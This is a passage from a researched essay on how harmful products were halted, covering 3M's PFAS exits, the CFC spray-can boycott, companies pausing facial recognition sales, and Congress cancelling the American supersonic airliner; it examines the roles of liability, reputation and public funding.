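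Companies can also keep the probability of being held liable low by not researching the harm they may be causing. In 1991, DuPont's executives refused to fund more research on PFOA exposure and decided to "do the study after we are sued". Shapira and Zingales point out that heavier damages would not solve this problem and might make it worse, because they also increase the incentive to hide evidence.

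### More damage than a company can pay for

A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so D stops growing once damages reach the value of the firm, and shareholders lose nothing more from any further harm. ProPublica cites an estimate by New York University researchers that PFOA and a related chemical, PFOS, cost as much as $62 billion in one year through illness, disability and health care. 3M (2026) put the market value of its shares held by outside investors at about $80.7 billion, which would cover less than 16 months of costs at that rate.

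The asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of lawsuits from people with asbestos diseases. These diseases usually appear decades after someone breathes in the fibres, and American use of asbestos had peaked in 1973. By the time the lawsuits ruined the company, most of the people liability would have protected had already breathed in the fibres.

The EPA spent nearly ten years and compiled a 45,000-page record before banning asbestos in 1989, and a federal court then struck down the ban. Higgins reports that the agency had not since tried to ban another substance under the same part of the law. 3M therefore had little reason to fear a quick ban on PFOS.

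### What 3M knew about PFOS

3M made PFOS, and chemicals that turn into it, for Scotchgard stain repellent, food packaging and firefighting foam. In 1975 two academic scientists, Warren Guy and Donald Taves, found an unidentified fluorine compound in blood from five American cities and asked 3M about it. According to the Plaintiffs Executive Committee's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery from Defendant 3M Company* (2022), a filing by lawyers suing 3M, the company chose to "plead ignorance". That November 3M chemist Richard Newmark compared the compound with ten of the company's own and found that it most closely resembled PFOS. According to a 3M timeline, Newmark said company lawyers urged his laboratory not to reveal this result.

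By 1979 3M had tested PFOS on rhesus monkeys, and 20 of the 28 in the study had died. The doses were far higher than anything people took in. Still, the toxicologist Harold Hodge told the company that "we could have a serious problem" if the levels in people were high and widespread and the chemical stayed in the body for long. His warning is missing from the official minutes. The plaintiffs' filing is partisan, but it quotes sworn testimony from 3M's corporate witness, who agreed that by 1980 the company had information that PFOS accumulated in the body, was widespread in human blood and killed monkeys. 3M had decided that this did not amount to a "substantial risk", which the law would have required it to report.

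3M went on to make millions of pounds of these chemicals a year. Jim Johnson, a senior scientist there, told ProPublica that he had found PFOS in ordinary people's blood in the 1970s. In the late 1990s he hired an outside laboratory to test workers' blood, knowing that it would test blood-bank samples for comparison. When the laboratory found PFOS in those samples too, he asked a new colleague, Kris Hansen, to check. She found it in blood from every American blood bank she tested. The only samples without it came from rural China or from before 3M made the chemical. 3M reported this to the EPA in May 1998 but didn't mention the old animal studies. After Hansen presented her findings to the chief executive in 1999, her manager restricted her to experiments that a supervisor had requested.

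### The first exit, in 2000

On 16 May 2000, 3M announced that it would phase out PFOS and related chemicals, mostly by the end of the year (3M, 2000). The products brought in about 2% of its nearly $16 billion in annual sales, or roughly $320 million. *Testimony of Lori Swanson* (Swanson, 2019) gives a higher figure of almost $500 million for the PFAS that 3M stopped making. Swanson, who sued 3M as Minnesota's attorney general, relied on testimony from that case. 3M expected the exit to cost a further $200 million.

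3M called the decision voluntary, and the EPA disputed this within days. Sloan (2000), in *The New York Times Article Today about the EPA's Version*, an email to 3M colleagues, passed on a report in which officials said they had pressed the company and would have acted themselves if it had not. They were worried about a 1998 study in which most of the offspring of rats given PFOS had died within four days. (Sloan was unimpressed. He wrote that a third of a gram of PFOS a day might make him sick too, but doubted that he could eat enough hamburgers, with their wrappers, to take in that much.)

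The EPA's threat was weaker than those officials implied. On the day of the announcement, the EPA's Charles Auer told foreign regulators that PFOS was an "unacceptable technology", but he also admitted in *Phaseout of PFOS* (Auer, 2000) that regulation "would have been difficult and time consuming at best". Higgins concludes from this that 3M had no ban to fear, that liability played at most a minor part, and that the company mainly wanted to do the right thing. His best evidence was that 3M had approached the EPA before the law required it to. Minnesota's lawsuit later brought out internal documents that largely undermine that argument, because they show that 3M had held much of the same evidence for about 20 years without telling the agency.

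The documents also show that managers were thinking about lawsuits. The 3M scientist Richard Purdy resigned in March 1999 and sent the EPA his resignation letter, which Swanson attached to her testimony. He wrote that 3M had told staff working on the chemicals not to write down their thoughts or discuss them by email, because of how this could look in a lawsuit. An outside adviser had already listed "human injury" among the legal issues in 1979, but 3M kept selling the chemicals. For two decades, liability seems to have affected what 3M put in writing more than what it made. The earliest lawsuit over these chemicals that Minnesota Public Radio (2005) mentions was brought by a factory worker in 2002.

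The share price is not much help either. According to edie's *Phase-out of POP-like chemical turns spotlight on fluorocarbons*, 3M's shares rose by $4.125, or almost 5%, on the day of the announcement. Higgins notes that some observers attributed the rise to relief about future liability. But in the report that Sloan forwarded, the shares were up only $1.125 two days later, so either the relief was brief or something else caused the rise.

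The main change between 1980 and 2000 was that the EPA had the evidence. The rat study was also new and alarming, but 3M had seen alarming animal results before and kept them to itself. On 4 May 2000, 3M gave the agency copies of 149 internal studies, some dating back to 1975, and 12 days later it announced the exit. The EPA was therefore probably a decisive cause, and without it 3M would most likely have gone on making PFOS for some years. The agency's legal powers were weak, but it could demand answers and publicly describe PFOS as toxic and almost indestructible. Once outsiders knew this, lawsuits were also more likely to succeed, so liability may have added to the pressure.

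3M also limited what it gave up. In 2002 it announced that it would replace PFOS with PFBS, another PFAS that does not break down. Purdy had warned in his letter that the replacements 3M was considering were just as stable as PFOS. PFBS later caused developmental and reproductive problems in animals, according to the Minnesota Department of Health.

Other companies continued to use some of the chemicals that 3M gave up. When 3M stopped supplying PFOA, DuPont began making its own and used it until 2013. PFOS was harder to replace because 3M had been the only American producer, though Auer thought there might also be factories in Italy, Germany, Japan and Russia. In 2002 the EPA effectively barred other firms from making or importing PFOS. This was much easier once no American company had a PFOS business to defend. In 2006 the EPA fined 3M $1.5 million for withholding studies for years, which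 was less than two days' sales of the products it had given up.

### The second exit, announced in 2022

3M said in December 2022 that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025. By then, lawsuits were a large and regular expense. Minnesota's case had taken seven years and produced 27 million pages of documents before 3M settled it in 2018 for $850 million. The state then published thousands of the company's internal records, which made it easier for others to sue. Cities and towns with polluted water were among thousands of plaintiffs, and 3M agreed in 2023 to pay water suppliers up to $12.5 billion.

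3M (2022) put its annual PFAS sales at $1.3 billion, with a margin of about 16% before interest, tax and depreciation, or about $208 million a year. The water settlement could therefore cost up to 60 years of these earnings. Leaving the business would cost another $1.3 billion to $2.3 billion, though 70% to 80% of this would be non-cash charges.

Most of the $12.5 billion was for pollution that had already happened, so 3M could not avoid it by stopping. The exit made financial sense only if it prevented enough new claims. Ten more years of earnings at $208 million, discounted at 10%, are worth about $1.3 billion, and staying would also save roughly $0.5 billion in cash exit costs. If, as an invented example, continuing led to $5 billion of further damages due in five years, those damages would be worth $3.1 billion today, and leaving would make financial sense if the chance of being held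 liable was above 58%. If they were due in 30 years, they would be worth less than $0.3 billion today, and leaving would lose money even if liability were certain. In the 1970s 3M could reasonably expect the long delay, but by 2022 it was facing experienced lawyers who already had its files.

3M's statement, reprinted in WaterTech Online's *3M to exit PFAS manufacturing by end of 2025* (2023), cites "accelerating regulatory trends" among several reasons for the exit. The most important American rule came later, in April 2024, when the EPA limited PFOS and PFOA in drinking water to four parts per trillion each, so 3M must have been acting partly on rules it expected. Regulation and liability are hard to separate, because a stricter limit makes water suppliers filter out more PFAS and so lets them demand more money from the polluter. Either might have been enough to end the business. With neither,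 3M would probably have stayed, since it had kept making other PFAS for two decades after it gave up PFOS.

At the time of the first exit, in 2000, the evidence prompted the EPA to press 3M before anyone had proved harm to people, and liability was at most a worry about the future. By the second exit, in 2022, scientists had linked PFAS to several diseases, and plaintiffs could use that research to claim billions. Liability was very likely decisive in the second exit, or would have been if regulators had not also been moving to restrict PFAS. But it took effect more than 40 years after Hodge's warning.

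3M says that it completed its exit from PFAS manufacturing at the end of 2025. Its promise about using PFAS was weaker: it would "work to discontinue" them in its products. More than 16,000 of those products contained PFAS, and ChemSec's *3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025* (2026) reports that thousands still do. Other companies still make PFAS, and Minnesota Star Tribune's *3M ends PFAS manufacturing on schedule* (2026) reports that 3M expects to keep using PFAS from outside suppliers in some of its products. Minnesota has also sued 3M again over contamination near the company's Cottage Grove plant, according to FOX 9's *3M faces new lawsuit over 'forever chemicals' pollution in Minnesota*.

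## Reputation and customers: spray cans and facial recognition

Damage to a company's reputation can come much sooner than lawsuits like those against 3M. A halt is reputational when a company stops because it is losing customers, staff or political goodwill, before it has any legal duty to stop. These losses can occur without proof that would satisfy a court, as long as enough people believe the accusation and can take their money, work or votes elsewhere.

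Shoppers can rarely boycott a chemical maker, because they don't buy from it, but they can boycott a brand that uses the chemical. Even a small boycott may persuade the brand to switch if it can do so cheaply. Suppose a deodorant brand makes $10 million a year in profit and buys $2 million of CFCs. If 5% of its customers leave because of the ozone layer, it loses about $500,000 a year in profit. If another propellant would cost an extra $300,000 a year, the brand should switch. Its supplier then loses $2 million in annual sales, although 95% of the brand's customers never changed their habits. The supplier can't switch as cheaply, because it would have to give up the product itself.

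### The spray-can boycott

Molina and Rowland called for a boycott of spray cans containing CFCs in September 1974, three months after their article in *Nature*. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025) reports that in November NRDC petitioned a US regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), to ban the cans, and that in February 1975 the television comedy *All in the Family* brought the danger to a mass audience.

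On 17 June 1975 S. C. Johnson, also known as Johnson Wax, announced that it had removed CFCs from its production lines. It was the fifth-largest American maker of spray cans, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*. Its chief executive, Sam Johnson, said only that the company's own scientists thought the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone might be right. The company explained the decision in full-page advertisements and planned new labels telling shoppers to "use with confidence", making the absence of CFCs a selling point over its rivals.

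Sherwin Williams, Bristol Myers and Mennen followed in July. The CPSC turned down NRDC's petition that same month, so the federal regulator was not forcing them to act. But Oregon had passed a ban in June, to take effect in 1977, and Maxwell and Briscoe report bills in a dozen states. A national brand would have found it awkward to make separate cans for Oregon.

It is hard to tell how much S. C. Johnson sacrificed, because the company gives no figures for what it lost. In *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, it recalls that it stopped selling sprays in several countries where it had no alternative yet, and left the British antiperspirant market, which it had led. It also recalls that the new propellants, propane and isobutane, were among the cheapest gases and eventually saved it millions of dollars. Most likely the company took a real risk in 1975 that soon paid for itself.

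### How far the market moved before the ban

In their 2018 paper, Andersen and colleagues write that almost every American company had dropped CFCs before the federal ban of 1978. Official figures suggest that this is an overstatement. According to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), spray cans released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a fall of 41%. When federal agencies proposed the ban in May 1977, the CPSC expected it to affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion cans sold each year. Some of the fall must also have come from companies preparing for the ban, because the agencies had announced their plans in autumn 1976.

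The change from 1974 to 1975 better measures what customers did, since no federal plan existed yet. Resources' *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout*, a magazine article from the time, reports that world use of CFCs fell by about 15% that year after growing by about 10% a year. The whole fall was in the United States, which accounted for half of world use, so American use must have dropped by roughly 30%.

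The article attributes this drop to bad publicity, but that can't be the full explanation. Spray cans accounted for 62% of US use of the two main CFCs in 1974, according to Bohm's *Controlling Refrigerant Uses Chlorofluorocarbons*. If spray cans alone had caused the drop, their use of CFCs would have almost halved in a year, a larger fall than the EPA's figures show over four years. The recession of 1974–75 probably explains part of the difference.

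Customers began the move away from CFCs in spray cans, and the law completed it. Customers acted on weaker evidence than the government's advisers wanted. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that regulators could wait two more years for better measurements, because the delay would cause perhaps fewer than five extra deaths a year, and those deaths would occur more than a century later.

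Shoppers could act early because they gave up little by switching. The CPSC reported that cans without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less. Some used propane or similar gases, which catch fire easily, and others used compressed gas, which loses pressure as the can empties. But anyone who disliked both could buy a roll-on deodorant. Shoppers could also tell from the labels which cans to avoid.

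### Why refrigerators did not follow

Households had no such choice with refrigerators, because no CFC-free model was available. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) points out that companies had originally adopted CFCs to replace refrigerants such as ammonia, which were toxic or flammable. Doing without a refrigerator would have been a real sacrifice and would barely have reduced CFC releases, since home refrigeration caused less than 1% of the worldwide total in the mid-1970s. A spray can releases its gas with each use, while a refrigerator keeps its gas sealed in until it leaks or someone scraps the appliance.

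Refrigerator makers therefore had little to fear from shoppers, and no rival could advertise a cleaner model. Until 1988 the refrigeration and air-conditioning industry disputed the ozone science and claimed that alternatives were unsafe or unavailable, according to Andersen and colleagues.

The boycott did not reduce world emissions for long either. Andersen and colleagues show that total emissions stayed level from 1975 to 1984, because CFC producers made up for the lost spray-can sales by promoting new uses, such as cleaning electronics. Emissions then rose quickly until 1987.

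### Foam packaging in 1988

Makers of foam food containers switched chemicals under pressure from a few large customers. In 1986, environmentalists and schoolchildren protested against the CFCs in McDonald's packaging. In April 1988, 15 container makers agreed to give up the most harmful CFCs by the end of the year. The Los Angeles Times reported that McDonald's and other chains had warned they would otherwise stop buying. The head of the trade association said the industry "obviously doesn't want to lose these accounts".

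The switch was easy. DuPont and another producer, Allied, already sold a substitute that did 95% less damage to ozone. It cost slightly more, and the containers would look almost the same. The 15 companies also used only about 2% of the CFCs in the United States.

Reputation doesn't fully explain the change, because DuPont had announced a month earlier that it would stop making CFCs, so the container makers would have had to switch eventually. But DuPont had set no date, and the restaurant chains' threat is the best explanation for why the container makers gave themselves less than nine months.

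### Error rates in facial recognition

Facial recognition software identifies people by comparing a picture of a face with stored faces. Related programs guess a person's sex or age. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial programs that guess sex. They ran the programs on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and compared the errors by sex and skin tone.

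| Company | Errors for darker-skinned women | Errors for lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ (China) | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% |

The study showed that companies were selling programs that worked much worse for some people than for others, apparently without having checked for this. It did not show how often police would arrest the wrong person, because guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them.

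All three companies responded by releasing improved versions of their products within seven months. In a 2019 follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft and 17.0% for IBM. They also tested Amazon's program, Rekognition, for the first time and found an error rate of 31.4%. Amazon disputed their methods and kept selling Rekognition to police.

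Greater accuracy addresses only one of the objections to facial recognition, since a program that makes no mistakes is more useful for tracking people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has long argued that the technology is too dangerous whether or not it is accurate, as Guariglia (2025) writes in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*.

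In 2018 more than 450 Amazon employees also signed a letter asking the company to stop selling Rekognition to police. But a shareholder proposal to stop sales to governments won only 2.4% of the vote in 2019.

### June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against racist policing spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM's chief executive told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later, Amazon barred police from using its facial recognition service, Rekognition, for a year to give Congress time to pass rules. The next day Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police until a national law governed its use.

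The error rates had been public for more than two years by then, and nobody published important new ones that month, so the protests almost certainly determined the timing. The studies also mattered, because without them the protesters would have had less reason to single out this software.

None of the three companies gave up much money. CNBC reported that facial recognition had not brought IBM significant revenue, and Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to American police. Amazon did not publish its police revenue, but *The Washington Post* reported in 2019 that a sheriff's office in Oregon paid about $7 a month for its searches. If all of the roughly 18,000 US police agencies had paid the same, Amazon would have received about $1.5 million a year. Large forces would have paid more, but even a hundred times that total would have been about 0.04% of Amazon's 2020 sales. The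 companies also gave up a chance to grow in this market, and outsiders cannot estimate how much that chance was worth.

Other companies kept selling facial recognition, including Clearview AI, a start-up that had copied billions of photographs from the internet, and NEC, a large Japanese electronics company. Later that June, *The New York Times* described the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested in January after a false match. The system that produced the match used software from NEC and a smaller American firm, so earlier halts at IBM, Amazon and Microsoft would not have prevented the arrest.

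### Meta's shutdown in 2021

In November 2021 Meta shut down the system that recognised faces in photographs on Facebook, and said it would delete more than a billion stored face templates. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had switched the feature on, but Meta did not charge for it. The company cited public concern and unclear rules. It had also just agreed to pay $650 million to users in Illinois who had sued over the collection of their face data. Given the size of that settlement, liability probably mattered at least as much as reputation.

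Meta returned to facial recognition in 2024, when it began testing it against advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces. In June 2026, *WIRED* found code for an unreleased feature called NameTag, apparently meant to identify people seen through Meta's smart glasses. Meta said that it was still only exploring the idea (Horne, 2026, *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). The code was on 50 million phones, and Meta removed it a day after the report (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app one day*). Meta lost very little by removing code that nobody could use yet, and it can put the code back.

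### What remains of the halts in 2026

| Company | What it stopped | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | General-purpose facial recognition | Signed a British government contract in 2023 that includes face matching |
| Amazon | Police use of Rekognition | Extended the halt in 2021 with no end date |
| Microsoft | Sales to American police until a national law | Congress has not passed such a law |
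| Meta | Face recognition in Facebook photographs | Has used the technology for other purposes since 2024 |

IBM's British contract was worth £54.7 million, probably far more than the company gave up in 2020. IBM argued that the system was not general-purpose and so did not break its promise. That is a defensible reading of the promise, but few people who heard the 2020 announcement would have expected it.

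Amazon's halt remains in force until the company decides otherwise, but it covers police, not armies. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* describes a November 2026 report in *The Guardian* that the Israeli army had moved 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 for facial recognition. *The Guardian* cited leaked documents and military sources.

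Amazon and Microsoft had both left the lasting decision to Congress. In September 2026, lawmakers were still reviving a bill to restrict federal use of the technology (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Police elsewhere are expanding their use of it. In August 2026, campaigners asked police in Nottinghamshire, England, to drop a plan for live facial recognition (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live*).

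### When rivals follow

S. C. Johnson's rivals copied it within weeks because they sold to the same shoppers, some of whom objected to CFCs and could easily buy another brand. IBM's rivals had no such reason to follow IBM, because the police who bought facial recognition still wanted it and the people who objected were not customers. Protesters could embarrass Amazon, which has shoppers and a large staff to keep happy, but they had much less influence over Clearview, which depended on police for its business.

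Concern for reputation can therefore be enough to make companies give up a harmful product when the buyers themselves object, can recognise the product and have a cheap substitute. Even then, some spray-can companies did not switch until a law required it. When the objectors are outsiders, their pressure mostly drives out of the market the sellers with other business to protect, who are often the ones outsiders can influence most.

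Amazon workers are again objecting to the company's sales of facial recognition. *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition* (Saunders, 2026), an article on an activist news site, reports that a group of workers started a petition in November 2026 against selling the technology to Israel. If Amazon agreed, the Israeli army would lose a convenient supplier, but it could look for another whose staff and customers do not object.

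## Public money withdrawn: the American supersonic airliner

The Boeing 2707 was a planned American airliner that would have flown at almost three times the speed of sound. Taxpayers were covering most of the development cost, and when Congress stopped paying in 1971, the project was cancelled before Boeing had finished even a prototype. The airliner was easier to stop than facial recognition, whose opponents could not cut off its makers' income because the police were paying. Congress made the decision as the funder, and the US government did so again in 2014, when it paused grants for some research on dangerous viruses.

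### Why the government was paying

Britain and France had agreed to build a supersonic airliner, Concorde, and in June 1963 Pan American took options on six. President Kennedy announced an American rival the same month. Private firms were unlikely to build one without government help. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent*, the institute that supplied the market estimates for Kennedy's proposal had found "no economic justification" for the plane. Even the manufacturers bidding for the contract could make only a marginal case that it would compete with large ordinary jets.

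The government therefore offered to pay three-quarters of the development cost, and raised its share to about 90% for the prototypes. Airlines reserved 122 aircraft, according to HistoryLink, but a reservation cost very little compared with a plane. *Going Nowhere Fast*, in Invention & Technology, describes airline heads who had been reluctant about a supersonic airliner around 1959 because they were only starting to pay for their first jets.

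A hypothetical example illustrates the effect of the subsidy. Suppose finishing development costs $1.5 billion, and the manufacturers expect to earn $400 million from sales before counting that cost. If the government pays 90% of it, they spend $150 million and make a $250 million profit. If the government pays nothing, they lose $1.1 billion. After Congress withdrew funding in 1971, Boeing was still legally free to finish the plane with private money, but nobody provided it. This suggests that the plane would probably have lost money without the subsidy.

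### Kennedy's three reasons to stop

Kennedy told Congress in 1963 that the project might have to change or end if engineers failed to solve the technical problems, the plane was unprofitable, or its sonic boom disturbed the public too much.

An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a shock wave, like the bow wave of a motorboat. People on the ground hear it as a boom along the plane's whole supersonic route, in a strip tens of miles wide. Engineers measure the boom by the sudden rise in air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Kennedy's proposal limited it to 1.5 psf in cruise and 2 psf during acceleration, and compared 2.5 psf to thunder or an explosion at close range.

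Boeing won the contract with a wing that could swing back in flight, but the machinery proved too heavy. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the project, then had to choose between a less economical plane, a louder one and cancellation. It chose the louder one. An unnamed official told *The New York Times*, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." The design grew from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds, and the expected boom rose to 2 pounds per square foot in cruise and 3.5 during acceleration.

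President Nixon commissioned two reviews when he took office in 1969. A committee of senior officials reported that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic boom intolerable, and seriously doubted that the plane could compete with ordinary jets. A panel of outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending the contracts. Nixon went ahead with the plane anyway that September, and his staff tried to keep both reports confidential.

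By then, as *The Supersonic Transport* points out, all three of Kennedy's conditions for stopping the project had been met. These conditions had the same weakness as DuPont's promise to give up CFCs, because the people who wanted to continue also judged whether the conditions for stopping had been met. Garwin later told Congress that each time Boeing missed a specification, the FAA issued an easier one.

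### 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City

The best evidence on how people would react to the boom came from a 1964 trial. From February to July, military jets produced 1,253 sonic booms over the Oklahoma City area, with eight scheduled each day and none at night. Interviewers questioned almost 3,000 residents three times, asking among other things whether they could learn to live with eight booms a day indefinitely. Borsky's *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* reported the results.

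| Period | Average boom under the flight path | Could learn to live with it |
|---|---|---|
| First 11 weeks | 1.13 psf | Over 90% |
| Next 8 weeks | 1.23 psf | 81% |
| Last 7 weeks | 1.60 psf | 73% |

About a quarter of residents said at the end that they could not accept the booms, and 56% were seriously annoyed, but fewer than 5% ever called the FAA to complain. The complaint count badly understated the annoyance, partly because 70% of residents did not know where to complain and few thought complaining would do any good.

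Both sides quoted the finding that 73% of residents could accept the booms. Borsky called this an overwhelming majority. In a commentary on the report, the FAA's deputy head for the project and the chairman of a National Academy of Sciences committee wondered more cautiously how large a majority a democracy should require. Critics replied that "only" 73% could accept the booms, even in a city where many people worked in aviation. If regular routes had exposed 40 million Americans (an invented figure) and the same 27% could not accept the booms, that would have been almost 11 million people.

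The trial also did not establish why acceptance had fallen. The booms grew louder as the weeks passed, so residents might have objected to the extra noise or become tired of the booms. Borsky thought it was mostly the noise, in which case a quieter plane would have solved the problem. But according to the commentary, the air force deliberately lowered the intensity for a time in July, with no apparent effect on opinion. If people were losing patience, acceptance would have kept falling below 73% had the booms continued.

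Damage was another source of dispute. Residents filed 4,530 claims, mostly for things like cracked plaster and broken glass, and the government paid out $218,000. But in test houses the FAA had rented, engineers found no discernible damage beyond some cracked paint, and the commentary concluded that there had been little cause for alarm.

None of this tested the plane Boeing eventually designed. Compared with the average boom in the last weeks of the trial, its boom would have been a quarter stronger in cruise and more than twice as strong during acceleration. In 1968 the project's director still believed that people would come to accept the boom, and the FAA kept basing many of its sales forecasts on supersonic flights over land.

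### As loud as fifty jumbo jets

Boeing could have avoided the sonic boom problem by limiting supersonic flight to the sea, but takeoff noise would have remained a problem. The FAA had rejected a relatively quiet engine in favour of a much louder one. Garwin told Congress that one supersonic airliner would make as much noise at the airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together.

The figure came from the perceived noise decibel scale, on which the new plane would reach 125 and the limit for ordinary jets was 108. Every 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, so a difference of 17 means 10^1.7, or about 50 times as much. But a rise of 10 decibels sounds only about twice as noisy, so the plane would have sounded 2^1.7, or a little over three times, as noisy as one jumbo jet. Garwin's comparison was correct, since 50 jumbo jets would also sound only about three times as noisy as one,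 but few listeners probably understood it that way.

A plane three times as noisy would still have been a serious problem for people near airports. Laurence Moss, an engineer who helped organise the opposition, calculated that it would be as disturbing at 15 miles as an ordinary jet at one mile. In October 1970 the Federation of American Scientists sent every senator maps showing that the engine noise would affect metropolitan areas including most or all of New York, Los Angeles and Seattle, where Boeing was based.

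### Water vapour, nitrogen oxides and ozone

The threat to the ozone layer came up late and was far less certain. In May 1970 Russell Train, chairman of the president's Council on Environmental Quality, told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that a fleet of 500 supersonic airliners could increase water vapour by 50% to 100% over some years in the part of the stratosphere where they would fly. The extra water could destroy some ozone and change the climate. Train had sat on Nixon's 1969 review committee. An aide to Senator William Proxmire, the project's main opponent, said Train's testimony gave a "stamp of seriousness" to what had sounded like a scare story.

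Water vapour turned out to be probably the lesser problem. Jet engines are hot enough to make nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitric oxide (NO). In 1970 the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen described how it destroys ozone:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The nitric oxide comes out of the reaction unchanged and can destroy more ozone, as can the chlorine from CFCs, which Molina and Rowland described in 1974. Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, applied this to airliners at a meeting in Colorado that opened on 18 March 1971, the day the House of Representatives voted to end the project. In August he estimated in *Science* that a large fleet could cut the ozone layer by about half.

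Johnston's estimate was very uncertain. Scientists had no reliable measurements of how much nitric oxide the stratosphere contained naturally, so they could not tell how much difference the aircraft would make. The administration's project director, William Magruder, told Congress that there was no evidence of likely significant harm to the atmosphere, when it would have been fairer to say that nobody knew. His claim is also hard to reconcile with the advice that officials had received.

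The Climatic Impact Assessment Program, a large federal study sometimes credited with ending the project, reported in 1975, almost four years after the last vote. It found that the few Concordes and Soviet airliners then planned would do little harm, but that a large fleet would need much cleaner engines. A few years later, chemists revised the speed of one reaction, and some models then predicted that the exhaust would slightly increase ozone. After further revisions, the models predicted a loss again. Congress would have had to wait until well into the 1980s for the scientists to agree.

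As a compromise on the uncertainty, Nixon repeated a pledge in *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* not to start production "until all environmental concerns have been thoroughly satisfied". Congress was voting on money for only two prototypes, which could not have done measurable damage to the ozone layer and might have taught engineers something about noise. But Congress had good reason to doubt that anyone would stop the programme later, after spending far more, since the administration had already ignored two unfavourable reviews.

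### The votes of 1970 and 1971

Accounts give different dates and vote counts for the end of the project, partly because Congress rejected it several times, including twice in the House on 18 March 1971. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* gives the House results as 218 to 204, then 215 to 204 when members confirmed the decision by roll call. The Voteview roll-call database entry *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23* gives the Senate result six days later as 46 to 51, which newspapers often printed as 51 to 46 against the plane.

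| Date | Chamber | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1970 | House | Continue funding | Passed, 176–172 |
| 3 December 1970 | Senate | Continue funding | Rejected, 52 against and 41 for |
| 18 March 1971 | House | End funding | Passed, 215–204 |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | Restore money for two prototypes | Rejected, 46–51 |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | Remove $85.3 million meant to revive the project | Passed, 58–37 |
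| 29 July 1971 | House | Settle the funds for closing it down | Passed, 307–99 |

After the Senate's first refusal, the two chambers had agreed on a compromise that funded the work until March 1971. The vote on 24 March was over $134 million, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST* (1971). The House changed its mind again in May, so the Senate had to reject the project once more.

Nixon lobbied hard for the plane. Time's *How the SST Died* reports that he telephoned one wavering Republican before the March vote to plead for his support, but he lost 17 Republican senators. The 1970 election had not changed the count, because the 11 new senators opposed the plane by the same margin as their predecessors. Sitting members had changed their minds during 1970.

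Ending the project led to 7,500 layoffs, according to HistoryLink. The companies lost less than they might have. The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971) reports that the Senate voted 92 to 3 to pay about $155 million to the manufacturers and to the airlines that had invested.

### Danger or waste?

Economic doubts alone had not stopped the project, though officials had known about them since 1963. In late 1969, after the review committee's unfavourable papers had become public, Congress still approved the money by a large margin. Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington, one of the plane's chief supporters, chaired a committee that other senators needed favours from, and he used that leverage.

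The boom was also a known problem before 1969, but more and more people cared about it. William Shurcliff, who had helped run a Harvard-MIT particle accelerator, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967 with the Harvard biologist John Edsall. He ran the league mostly on weekday evenings, mailing newsletters to about 4,000 members with an addressing machine he had built in his attic. His handbook against the plane sold more than 100,000 copies. In 1970, an election year, environmental groups made the plane a national issue, and an aide to Magnuson later said that trading votes no longer worked once the whole country was watching.

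The campaign attacked the cost as much as the noise. Fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, published statements opposing the plane on economic grounds. When the Transportation Department sent each member of Congress a map of the contracts their state could expect, the economist George Eads drew a second map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they would receive. Moss calculated that the plane would burn about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a Boeing 747.

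*The Supersonic Transport* concludes that the public turned against the project because it seemed a waste of taxpayers' money on a plane that would be a serious nuisance. The plane would have won in March 1971 if six House members or three senators had voted the other way, so any argument that persuaded even a few members could have decided the result. Cost and noise were very probably both decisive. Nitrogen oxides probably were not, because the Senate had already rejected the plane in December 1970, before Johnston raised the issue.

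The two causes were also hard to separate. A plane barred from flying supersonically over land has fewer routes, so the sonic boom was itself a reason to expect poor sales. Nixon's transport secretary had conceded in 1969 that the plane would not fly supersonically over the United States, although there were signs that the administration hoped to change this later.

If Congress had kept paying, the American airliner might have fared as Concorde did. Britain and France finished Concorde, which was in service from 1976 to 2003. Pan American and TWA had given up their options in January 1973, and only 14 aircraft entered airline service, almost entirely with the two countries' national airlines. British Airways made money on its Concorde flights in later years, but only because the government had let it have the planes for far less than they cost. The two governments never recovered their development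 costs.

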